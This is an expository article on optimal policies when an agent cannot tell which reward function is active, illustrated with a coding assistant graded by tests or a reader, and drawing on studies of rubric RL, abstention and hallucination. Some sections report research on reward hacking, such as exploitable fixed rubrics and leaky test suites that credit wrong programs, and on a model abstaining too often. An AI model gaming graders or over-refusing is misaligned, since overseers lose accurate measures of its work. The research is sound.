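# Optimal behavior when the agent cannot observe which reward function is active

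## Policies, rewards and a hidden choice of grader

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. The textbook theory assumes that a single rule assigns the rewards. Many practical problems have several candidate rules, only one of which scores the agent at any given time, and the agent cannot tell which. For example, a website serves visitors with different tastes without knowing who is visiting, and a language model in training writes an answer without knowing whether a test suite, a person or another model will grade it. The best behavior for such an agent differs from the behavior training produces often enough that the two need separate treatment, but both analyses start from the same model.

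### The standard model

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent that acts repeatedly. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can distinguish. Some policies depend on the whole history of states and actions, while those that depend only on the current state are called stationary.

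The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

R(π, r) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here t is the step number and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

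Most of what follows rests on a rearrangement of that formula, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out in full. The expected total is a sum over time, and each term in it is itself a sum over state-action pairs: the probability of being in s and taking a at time t, multiplied by r(s, a). Swapping the order of the two sums gathers, for each pair, everything that multiplies its reward. Call the gathered quantity μ(s, a):

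μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

R(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all pairs

The state-action frequencies μ(s, a) measure how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. They depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward.

An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows why this is convenient. An agent starts in a neutral state, moves to either state G or state B, returns to the neutral state, and repeats this forever. Its choices in the neutral state determine the probability q of landing in G. With γ = 0.5, the discounted time in the neutral state is 4/3, in G it is 2q/3, and in B it is 2(1 − q)/3. If a grader gives a reward of 1 for each visit to G and 0 otherwise, the return is 2q/3. If another grader rewards B instead, the same policy's return is 2(1 − q)/3, which can be calculated without running the process again.

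For any fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward function, so the return under α·r1 + β·r2 is α times the return under r1 plus β times the return under r2. A single blended reward can therefore stand in for a hidden one when the agent knows the odds of each reward function and gets no clues about which is active.

The return is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late state depends on the product of the probabilities of several earlier choices. In general, it is not linear in the transition probabilities either, so uncertainty about the reward is a much milder problem than uncertainty about how the world responds to actions. The set of achievable frequencies is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, and each point in it corresponds to some stationary policy.

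### A coding assistant with two graders

In the example used throughout, a user asks a coding assistant for a function, and the assistant can give one of three answers. Answer A passes every test, but its code is too dense for any reader to follow. Answer B is clear and well explained but fails the tests. Answer C passes most of the tests and is fairly readable. Grader T runs the tests, and grader R is a reader who judges clarity.

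| Answer | Grader T (tests) | Grader R (reader) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 |

This is a Markov decision process with one state, three actions and one step. Discounting plays no role, and the state-action frequencies are the probabilities pA, pB and pC with which the assistant gives each answer. Its return is pA + 0.7pC if T is the grader and pB + 0.7pC if R is. Neither grader ranks C first. Using a scale from 0 to 1 for both graders is an assumption that matters, because doubling only R's scores can change which policy is best, although doubling every score cannot.

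A real language model chooses tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another, rather than picking from three answers. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) writes the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. When the grader scores only finished responses, treating the response as one action loses nothing that matters here.

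### What the agent can find out

*Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) defines a process with the usual states, actions and transitions but several reward functions. One of them is drawn at random at the start of every episode, with probabilities w1, w2 and so on, and the agent is never told which. The difficulty of the problem depends almost entirely on what the agent can infer indirectly about the active reward function.

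If the user's request states that an automated test suite will grade the answer, the active reward is part of the state, and the assistant can follow one rule for T and another for R without compromising between them. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) points out that giving the agent this information at the start turns the task back into an ordinary, fully observed decision problem.

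Or suppose the request doesn't mention grading but the project contains a folder of tests. The tests make T more likely but not certain. Scores can also be clues, but only if the agent's history includes them. In the standard theory, a history contains past states and actions but not past rewards. Grand-Clément illustrates the difference with one state, two actions and two possible reward functions, each of which rewards only one of the actions. An agent that observes a single reward can work out which function is active and act on that from then on, but one that observes only states and actions never finds out. The reward-mixing model includes past rewards in the history, so its agent can partly infer the active reward function, and the best policy changes accordingly.

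In the remaining case, the agent gets no clues about which reward function is active. Whatever history it has observed, each reward function is as likely to be active as it was at the outset. This demanding condition requires that the starting states and transitions be the same under every reward function, that the agent not observe its scores, and that the choice of grader be independent of the prompt. The last requirement fails easily. For example, if a company sends programming tasks to test suites and essays to human readers, the prompt alone largely reveals the grader.

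### When the choice happens

The hidden reward function may be drawn at random at every step, so that T scores one turn of a conversation and R the next. It may be drawn once per episode, so that one grader scores a whole conversation and another may score the next. Or it may be drawn only once, before the agent does anything.

The timing of the choice matters mostly because it determines how long a clue about the grader stays useful. If the grader is chosen independently at every step, learning who graded the last step doesn't help with the next one. If it is chosen once per episode, a clue stays useful until the episode ends, so the agent has reason to look for clues early. If the choice is permanent, a clue stays useful indefinitely. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes intermediate cases, in which the hidden context drifts from step to step, each value depending on the one before, so clues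 gradually become less useful.

The odds mean something different when the choice of grader is permanent. If a grader is drawn at random for each of ten thousand episodes, w1 is close to the share of episodes that T scores, and a policy can offset low scores from R with high scores from T. With a permanent choice there is only one draw, so the odds describe somebody's uncertainty about the grader, and a policy that does well on average may do badly with the grader that was drawn.

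The chooser's knowledge also matters. Grand-Clément considers this for changing transition probabilities, where an adversary may move before the current state is known, after it is known, or after the action is known as well. The same distinction applies to graders. If a manager reads the assistant's answer before deciding whether to run the tests or ask a reader, the choice is not a random draw with fixed odds, so results that assume such a draw do not apply.

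### Scores reach the optimizer, not the policy

It may seem odd to call a reward hidden when training consists of nothing but feeding rewards back. The resolution is that two different things receive information at two different times. The policy receives the prompt and produces a response. Afterwards a grader scores the response, and the training algorithm uses the score to change the policy's parameters. In the basic policy-gradient method, the update follows the average of

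r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, and the second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The score only multiplies that direction. It is nowhere among the inputs from which the model produced y.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) base their method on giving the judge information that the model lacks. The model gets only a scientific question to answer, while the judge also gets the source passage and a rubric, a weighted list of grading criteria. They compare the judge to an examiner with an answer key. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the model gets the user's message and the verifier separately gets the rubric.

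Trainers can also show the model grading criteria and gradually remove them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, place some of the criteria in the prompt while the model generates its answers. Within each group of answers to one question, the first is generated with the most criteria and the last with none, and the number shown across the group shrinks as training goes on. They compute the update from the probability of the answer given the question without the criteria, which trains the model to give such answers when the criteria are absent.

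The scores still shape the policy over time. If T grades every response throughout training, the updates will favor answer A, even though the assistant was never told about tests. A policy can't detect a permanent choice of grader from within a single response, but it will adapt to that choice over many updates unless it has stopped learning or was trained before the choice took effect. When the grader changes from episode to episode and nothing in the prompt reveals it, further training can make the parameters reflect how often each grader appears, but not which one comes next.

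### Where hidden graders occur in language-model training

Human annotators are the oldest source of a hidden choice of grader. Companies hire many annotators to compare pairs of answers, and the annotators disagree. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha regards that as a lower bound, since unanimous items tend to be easier. Over the whole dataset, the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some of this disagreement is surely carelessness rather than a lasting difference in standards, and these figures alone cannot separate the two. When a dataset keeps only combined scores, as one that Jha tried to include does, its users cannot even investigate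 which judge was active.

Other hidden choices are deliberate. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random subset of the grading criteria at every training step, roughly 30% or 50% of them in the main runs, because a fixed rubric is easy to exploit. In a run on medical questions without dropout, the score from a stronger judge outside the training loop peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Dropout softened such declines and, in the best case, raised the stronger judge's late-training score by 7 points. Within a step, all responses to a given prompt are graded on the same criteria, because the training method reinforces responses that score higher than others for the same prompt, and comparing scores based on different criteria would be meaningless.

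Some changing rubrics fit this model less well. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a new rubric at each turn of a conversation. This resembles choosing a new reward function at every step, but the agent can partly anticipate the criteria because it sees the same conversation the rubric is generated from. In *DR Tulu* (2025), the rubrics change in response to the agent's recent answers, for instance by adding a penalty once it starts including irrelevant code, so there is no fixed list of reward functions and no fixed probabilities for choosing among them.

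Faulty checkers are the third source, and their effect depends mostly on when the errors are drawn. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flips the results of programming tests at random, in some runs separately for every attempt and test, and in others for all the tests of one attempt together or for a whole group of attempts at once. Real test suites fail differently. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) stresses that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out as fresh noise does. This amounts to a permanent choice of the wrong grader for that task. The models in Zhang's runs showed no sign of learning to exploit the error. Over 400 training steps, the share of reward going to wrongly accepted programs stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the runs were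 short, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

The three sources also differ in how well the odds are known. Engineers who use rubric dropout set the odds themselves. A company that hires annotators can count how many comparisons each person judged, if it keeps the records. The flaws in a leaky test suite are unknown until someone checks for them, but checking can take little work. Zhang sampled sixteen solutions per task before training and ran them against a much larger set of tests. The resulting ranking of leaky tasks had a correlation of 0.80 with how the undeserved reward was later distributed across tasks.

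## With known odds, the best policy maximizes one blended reward

Suppose the coding assistant knows that the tests grade half of its answers and the reader grades the other half, but it can't tell from a request which grader it will get. Its best policy is to act as if one grader scored every answer with the average of the two scores. Weighting each reward function by its odds works for any number of reward functions and for tasks of any length, as long as the agent knows the odds, gets no clues about which function is active, and faces the same starting states and transitions under each one. Grand-Clément derives the result for problems with several objectives, where the weights express how much each objective matters, but the algebra is the same when the weights are odds.

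### Proof of the reduction

Let r1, …, rN be the possible reward functions and w1, …, wN their odds. The blended reward is

r̄(s, a) = w1·r1(s, a) + … + wN·rN(s, a)

The claim is that every policy π has an average return of R(π, r̄), where the average is over both the hidden choice of reward function and the randomness of the process.

Start by splitting the average according to which reward function is active. Since ri is active with probability wi,

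average return = Σᵢ wi · (average return when ri is active)

The policy cannot depend on i, because the agent never observes it, and the starting states and transitions do not depend on i either. Every sequence of states and actions therefore has the same probability whichever reward function is active. It follows that the state-action frequencies μ(s, a) are also the same in every case, and the average return when ri is active is Σ μ(s, a)·ri(s, a), with one common μ. Now swap the order of the two sums:

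Σᵢ wi Σ μ(s, a)·ri(s, a) = Σ μ(s, a) Σᵢ wi·ri(s, a) = Σ μ(s, a)·r̄(s, a) = R(π, r̄)

The middle step depends on the conditions because it needs a common μ. A clue would let the agent behave differently under different reward functions, so there would be no common μ. The same would happen if the transitions differed, and Grand-Clément notes that finding the best average policy is then NP-hard (no known method is fast in all cases), even with two equally likely models.

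Because the equality holds for every policy and not only for the best one, the blended reward ranks all policies exactly as the hidden-reward problem does. What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. They look for numbers v(s), one per state, that satisfy the Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ [ r̄(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·v(s′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to s′, the sum runs over the possible next states, and v(s) is the most the agent can collect on average from s onward. The equation has exactly one solution. If you put two guesses for v into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most γ times the difference between the guesses, so repeating the calculation converges to that solution from any starting guess.

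An agent that picks a maximizing action in each state collects v(s), and no other policy collects more, even one that uses the whole history or randomizes. Taking any action for one step and then collecting v from the next state yields at most v(s). Repeating this argument over H steps leaves a remainder that shrinks like γ^H and vanishes as H grows. So there is always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state.

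Hedging lowers the average reward here, as the earlier example with states G and B shows. Suppose the grader that rewards G is active with probability 0.6. Always heading for G then earns 0.4 on average, while matching the odds by landing in G with probability 0.6 earns about 0.35.

### When the best answer is neither grader's favorite

In the coding example, let w be the probability that the active grader is T, the test suite. Answer A then earns w on average, answer B earns 1 − w, and answer C earns 0.7 whatever w is. An assistant that knew which grader was active would give A to the tests and B to the reader, and would always earn 1.

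| Odds of T | A | B | C | Best answer | Gain from knowing the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | B | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | C | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | C | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | A | 0.2 |

C is the best answer whenever w is between 0.3 and 0.7. It ties with B at 0.3 and with A at 0.7. The best policy changes only at those two points, so the assistant can get the odds somewhat wrong without losing any reward. If it believes w is 0.5 and the true value is 0.65, C is still the best answer. If the true value is 0.8, giving C instead of A loses 0.1 per answer.

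Maximizing the blended reward does not always produce a compromise. If C scored 0.45 with each grader instead of 0.7, it would never be the best answer, because either A or B averages at least 0.5 at any odds. The assistant would then pick the answer that the more likely grader prefers, even though that answer scores 0 with the other grader.

The last column of the table is the value of knowing the active reward. It is the average reward from choosing the best policy for each reward function, minus the average reward from the best single policy. It cannot be negative, since an informed agent could always ignore the information. It is zero when one grader is certain to be active, or when one policy is best under every grader, such as giving an answer that passes every test and is perfectly clear. The agent should give up no more than this value to learn which reward is active, so at even odds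 the assistant should give up at most 0.3 in score to find out who is grading.

### Only the mean matters, whatever the timing

The proof depends only on the weighted average of the graders' scores for an action, not on how far the graders disagree. For example, an answer D that scored 1 with the tests and 0.4 with the reader would average 0.7 at even odds. An assistant that maximizes its average return would then be indifferent between C and D, even though C guarantees 0.7 and D could score only 0.4. It would also be indifferent between facing the two hidden graders and facing a single grader that always gave A and B 0.5 and gave C and D 0.7.

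This indifference comes from the goal of a high average return, not from the reward function being hidden. It would be a mistake for an agent that needs to avoid low scores. If the user will only accept answers that score at least 0.6, then the reward that matters is acceptance, which is 1 or 0. C is always accepted and D is accepted half the time, so C has the higher blended reward.

The simplest practical case is a noisy checker that gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the answer. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 1 − e, and an incorrect one receives e. As long as e is below one half, this is the true reward multiplied by a positive number (1 − 2e) and shifted by a constant (e). Grand-Clément notes that changing a single reward function this way does not change its optimal policies. Random flips like those in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* can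 slow learning, but they do not change which policy is best if they are equally likely for every answer. The leaky test suites that Zhang studied are different because they raise the average reward of particular wrong programs.

For the same reason, the timing of the draw does not matter. Whether the reward function is drawn at every step, once per episode or once for all time, an agent with no clues about the result faces the same odds at each step, so the expected reward for taking action a in state s is always r̄(s, a). Expected rewards can be added across steps even if the draws are not independent.

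How often the grader changes affects the spread of the total reward. Consider a two-turn conversation, without discounting, in which each grader is equally likely and the assistant gives answer A both times. If the grader is drawn independently each turn, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If one grader scores the whole conversation, the total is 0 or 2 with equal probability. In both cases the mean is 1, and answering C twice earns 1.4.

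### Sensitivity to the scale of the scores

The units of a reward function don't matter when it is the only one, but they can change the best policy when it is blended with another. Suppose the reader starts marking out of 3, so that she now gives answers A, B and C scores of 0, 3 and 2.1, while the tests still score from 0 to 1. The odds and her ranking of the answers are unchanged. But at even odds, the averages are now 0.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.4 for C, so the best answer switches from C to B.

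Multiplying one grader's scores by a factor has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying that grader's odds by that factor and then rescaling all the odds to add up to 1. Tripling the reader's scores at even odds is equivalent to giving her odds of 0.75 and the tests 0.25, which is outside the range where C wins. Doubling her scores gives the tests effective odds of one third, and C still wins with a blended score of 1.05 against 1.

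The problem also arises when everyone uses the same official scale, because some readers use only a small part of it. One reader might score A at 0.6, C at 0.67 and B at 0.7, which keeps the original preferences but shrinks the gaps between scores. At even odds A now averages 0.8, C 0.685 and B 0.35, so the tests almost entirely determine the choice. The reader loses influence because the gap between her best and worst scores is narrow. Her generosity has no effect, since adding 0.6 to all her scores shifts every answer equally. In a task that the agent can cut short, however, a constant bonus at each step would matter, because it rewards the agent for continuing.

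The best policy depends on how large each grader's preferences are in common units, which somebody has to choose. Saying that half the answers go to each grader therefore doesn't fully describe a blend, and neither does listing which answers each grader prefers. Whether training applies the intended weights is a separate matter.

### A hidden penalty for wrong answers

A model that answers factual questions can face the same problem when it does not know how much a mistake costs. Say that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns q − k(1 − q) on average, which is better than 0 when

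q > k/(1 + k)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule with a penalty of t/(1 − t), so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

Suppose k is 0 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2, and the model is given these odds but not the actual penalty. The blended penalty is 0.8, so the model should answer when q exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. A model given k would use a threshold of 0 when k is 0 and 0.8 when k is 4. The table gives the average scores at three levels of confidence.

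| Confidence q | Best choice with k hidden | Average score, k hidden | Average score, k known | Value of knowing k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Abstain | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | Answer | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

At a confidence of 0.3, the model stays silent and misses a chance to earn reward when mistakes carry no penalty. It answers at 0.6, even though answering loses reward on average when k is 4. Above 0.8, it should answer under either penalty, so knowing which one applies would not help.

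Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods, using the case where k is certainly 0. They represent a model's uncertainty about the correct answer as a probability distribution over possible graders. Each grader gives 1 to the responses it counts as correct and 0 to everything else, including "I don't know". Abstaining therefore has an average score of 0 across these graders, while at least one answer has a higher average, so some guess is always better. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday scores about 1/365 on average by naming a date. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this all-or-nothing grading.

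They also argue that adding a few tests that penalize errors would not help much, and the blended penalty shows why. If one benchmark in ten deducts 1 point for a mistake, the others deduct nothing, and a model cannot tell them apart, the average penalty is 0.1. The model should then guess whenever it is more than 9% confident.

The sensitivity to scale also appears when a grader, instead of penalizing mistakes, gives 0 for a wrong answer and partial credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that a penalty of k creates the same incentive as a credit of k/(1 + k). This equivalence holds only if the model can observe the grading rule. In the example, the equivalent credits are 0 with probability 0.8 and 0.8 with probability 0.2. The average credit is 0.16, so the model should answer whenever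 its confidence exceeds 0.16, whereas the threshold under penalties was 0.44. At a confidence of 0.3, it should guess under the credits but abstain under the penalties.

This happens because the conversion rescales each grader by a different factor. With penalties, the gap between the scores for a right and a wrong answer is 5 points under the strict grader and 1 point under the lenient one. With credits, the gap is 1 point under both. The hidden threshold is an average of the two known thresholds, each weighted by its grader's odds times this gap. Penalties therefore give the strict grader five times as much weight, relative to the lenient one, as credits do.

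### What happened when researchers stated the penalty

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks state the penalty in the prompt, telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This makes the hidden reward function visible, so a single model can be best at every threshold. If the threshold is unstated, they write, every model faces a trade-off unless it is always correct.

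Their 2026 experiment tested this on four leading models of the time with 4,326 short factual questions. They stated the rule as a credit for abstaining and converted the scores to the penalty scale. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, and from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5. These gains are only a rough measure of the value of knowing k, because stating the rule also makes clear that abstaining is allowed, and that alone could account for some of the improvement. The numbers in the rule did have some effect, since the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

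Stating that there was no penalty also helped GPT-5-mini, which had been too cautious. Without a stated rule, it declined to answer 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. By comparison, o4-mini declined 2.6%, got 20.6% right and got 76.8% wrong, so it looked better on accuracy alone. When the prompt asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. The earlier ranking had mostly reflected how each model behaved when the prompt didn't state the penalty for a mistake.

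At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four leading models had negative average scores, so each would have done better by never answering. They had the rule but overestimated their chances of being right. The formula k/(1 + k) is useful only when q is accurate.

Training a model to follow stated thresholds proved difficult. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the proposed prompt, drawing a new threshold at random for each training example. The trained model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated, as though the penalty were still hidden, and it abstained too much even when mistakes carried no penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues attributed this to the noise from training on many thresholds at once, while other researchers suspected that a single model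 lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) found a more mundane cause in how the training method, GRPO, scales rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of a group is right and half is wrong, the scaled rewards are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the scaled rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and those were rare.

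Removing the division solved that problem, but penalties near the top of the range then became large enough to dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all the rewards at a given threshold p by (1 − p) raised to a power b, which they increased from 0 to 1 over the course of training. Because the prompt states p, this only rescales the rewards for each p, and the best decision is still to answer when q exceeds p. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on more questions, from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the threshold, but its accuracy still fell short of the 90% required at the highest one. On the hardest set of factual questions, accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the stated threshold.

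In one of their comparisons, b was fixed at 1 throughout, and the model barely learned to tell the thresholds apart, even though the optimal policy is the same for every b. Reducing the problem to a blended or rescaled reward identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

Stating the penalty is in any case no remedy for everyday use, because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely put a confidence threshold in their requests. Wu and colleagues had more success with a method that leaves the threshold hidden. The model gives an answer along with a confidence p, and a separate rule shows the answer only if p is at least t. For each t they rescale the rewards so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2t − 1. Then they average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, treating each as equally likely. The result is a blended reward of

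2p·y − p²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the average of this is q² − (p − q)², which is highest when the model reports p = q. An honest report earns q² on average, exactly what a model that knew t in advance would earn by choosing whether to answer. Not knowing the threshold costs nothing here, because the decision that depends on it waits until somebody does know it. Honesty is the only best report because every threshold has some chance of applying. If the only possible thresholds were 0 and 0.8, as in the two-penalty example, a model that was 60% sure could report 0.3 or 0.7 and lose nothing.

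## How clues about the active reward change the best policy

The averaging result assumes that nothing the agent observes depends on which reward function is active. If the prompt contains a clue, the agent should still maximize a blend, but the weights become the probabilities of the reward functions given that clue. Bayes' rule supplies them. If Pr(c | i) is the chance of seeing clue c when ri is active, the new weight of ri is

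wi(c) = wi · Pr(c | i) / Σⱼ wj · Pr(c | j)

The earlier proof still applies because the clue can count as part of the starting state. Among episodes that begin with the same clue, the agent has no other information about which reward function is active, so the proof holds with wi(c) in place of wi. The agent may therefore optimize a different blend of reward functions for each clue.

Suppose the coding assistant starts at even odds between the two graders, and the files in a project point to the right one 90% of the time. When they point to the tests, answer A earns 0.9 on average and C earns 0.7. When they point to the reader, B earns 0.9. The assistant should therefore give the indicated grader's favorite, which gains it 0.2 per answer. If the files are right only 60% of the time, the favorite earns 0.6 and C remains best. At even odds, any clue that is right less than 70% of the time leaves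 the decision unchanged. Anyone who relied on the blend to produce the compromise answer would stop getting it once the clues were right more than 70% of the time.

The prior odds still matter. Suppose the tests grade only 20% of answers, so B is best without a clue. A 90% clue that points to the tests raises the probability that they are grading to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, which makes C the best answer by a small margin. At even prior odds, the same clue would have made A the best answer.

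### When the agent sees its scores

A score is also a clue, and it arrives during the episode. Grand-Clément's one-state example, in which each of two reward functions gives 1 for a different action and 0 otherwise, shows how much it can be worth. A policy that cannot see rewards can guarantee no more than an average of 1/2 per step, by choosing at random, for a total of 1/(2(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9, that is 5. A policy that sees rewards can choose at random once, then repeat the action if it earned 1 and switch if it earned 0. As Grand-Clément calculates, its return is

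1/2 + γ/(1 − γ)

which is 9.5 at γ = 0.9. An agent that knew the reward function from the start would earn 10.

At even odds, the blended reward in this example is 0.5 for both actions, so every policy gets a value of 5, including the one that earns 9.5. The averaging proof doesn't apply because the scores influence later actions, so the state-action frequencies differ between reward functions.

Expecting to see scores can also change the best first action. Suppose one grader scores a whole conversation, each grader is equally likely, and the assistant sees its score after every turn. Answer C earns 0.7 from either grader, so its score doesn't help identify the grader. Answer A earns 1 from one grader and 0 from the other, so its score does. Over two turns without discounting, giving C twice earns 1.4, while starting with A and then giving the grader's favorite answer earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5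 on average. Starting with A earns 0.2 less on the first turn and 0.3 more on each later turn, so over ten turns it averages 9.5 in total, compared with 7 for always giving C. C is still the best answer in a one-turn conversation, or if a new grader is chosen at random every turn.

An agent in this position doesn't have to remember its whole history. It is enough to keep track of the current state and the current weights w, which gives a modified Bellman equation:

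v(s, w) = maxₐ [ Σᵢ wi·ri(s, a) + γ · E v(s′, w′) ]

Here w′ stands for the weights after the agent has seen the next state and the reward. The first term is still a blended reward, so averaging remains correct for the immediate step. The second term includes whatever the agent gains by learning. If nothing the agent sees is informative, w′ equals w and the equation reduces to the original. Bordais and Raskin note that when the hidden choice stays fixed, the agent's uncertainty about it cannot grow on average.

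Grand-Clément judges a policy by its worst case, meaning its lowest return across the possible reward functions. He notes that, by this measure, the gain from 5 to 9.5 depends on there being only two such functions. If every weighted average of the two is also possible, which makes the set of reward functions convex, then one of these averages gives 0.5 for either action at every step. No policy can earn more than 5 under that function, however much it observes, so no policy can guarantee more than 5. Choosing at random at every step already guarantees that much.

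He proves that a policy that ignores past rewards can also match the best guarantee for any closed, bounded, convex set of reward functions. The set contains a reward function under which no policy can earn more than the guaranteed amount, and observing rewards doesn't raise the best possible return when the reward function is fixed.

This result concerns only worst-case guarantees, so it would be a poor reason to ignore scores. In the example, a policy that tries an action and then keeps to whichever one scores more than 0.5 has the same worst case as random choice, but it does better under every function in the larger set except one, where the two do equally well. A grader who always gives 0.5 also differs from an even chance of a grader who gives 0 or one who gives 1. The average score is the same, but the agent can identify the grader from a score only in the second case.

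### Learning what the hidden graders reward

So far the agent has known the possible reward functions and needed only to find out which one was active. In the reward-mixing problem that Kwon and colleagues studied in 2021, it must learn the functions themselves from many short episodes, each scored by one function drawn at random. In an ordinary decision process, the agent could average the rewards it saw for each state-action pair. Here that average gives only the mean reward across the functions, which does not show which state-action pairs have high rewards under the same function.

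For example, suppose answer A passes half the time on average. This could happen because one grader always passes it and the other never does, or because a single grader flips a coin. If A appears twice in one conversation, the first situation produces two passes or two failures, while the second often produces one of each. An early score therefore helps with later choices only in the first situation.

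Kwon and colleagues use such correlations to reconstruct the hidden functions. They assume two equally likely reward functions and scores of 0 or 1. Let p1(x) and p2(x) be the chances that state-action pair x scores 1 under each function, let p₊(x) be their average, and let p₋(x) be half their difference. If x and y occur in the same episode, the chance that both score 1 is

½·[p1(x)·p1(y) + p2(x)·p2(y)] = p₊(x)·p₊(y) + p₋(x)·p₋(y)

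The agent can measure the left side and both averages, so it can find the product p₋(x)·p₋(y) by subtraction. With enough of these products, it can solve for each p₋ and then compute p1 = p₊ + p₋ and p2 = p₊ − p₋.

In the coding example, each score can be read as a chance of passing. Answer A passes both times in half of the conversations where it appears twice, so the product for A with itself is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A and B never both pass in one conversation, so their product is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. For A and C it is 0.35 − 0.35 = 0. This makes p₋ 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0 for C. One grader always passes A and never B, the other does the opposite, and both pass C 70% of the time. Reversing all the signs would only swap the graders' names, which doesn't matter when the graders are equally likely. Otherwise, the signs matter and the reconstruction is more complicated.

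Some state-action pairs can never occur in the same episode, so the agent can't measure the correlation between their rewards and may be unable to identify the true reward functions. It doesn't need to, because a wrong model is good enough if it predicts the states and rewards that each policy would encounter. Correlations that no policy can encounter don't affect those predictions. The algorithm first explores to sample combinations of two state-action pairs, with more effort on those it can reach easily. It then fits two reward functions to the measured correlations, within their margins of error, and computes a nearly optimal policy for the fitted model.

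Let n be the number of state-action pairs and ε the shortfall in return that the agent will accept. The algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to n², multiplied by a polynomial in the episode length and 1/ε. Kwon and colleagues also prove that on some problems every method needs at least on the order of n²/ε² episodes. With 1,000 state-action pairs, n² is a million, so the dependence on correlations requires many episodes even with only two graders.

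The first algorithm from Kwon, Efroni and colleagues could need on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes to find a policy within ε of optimal when the two reward functions were hard to tell apart. Their 2022 paper, *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, reduced this to 1/ε² by no longer requiring the fitted reward functions to be close to the true ones. Recovering the true functions to accuracy ε would still take 1/ε⁴ episodes, so learning a good policy can take far less data than learning the reward functions.

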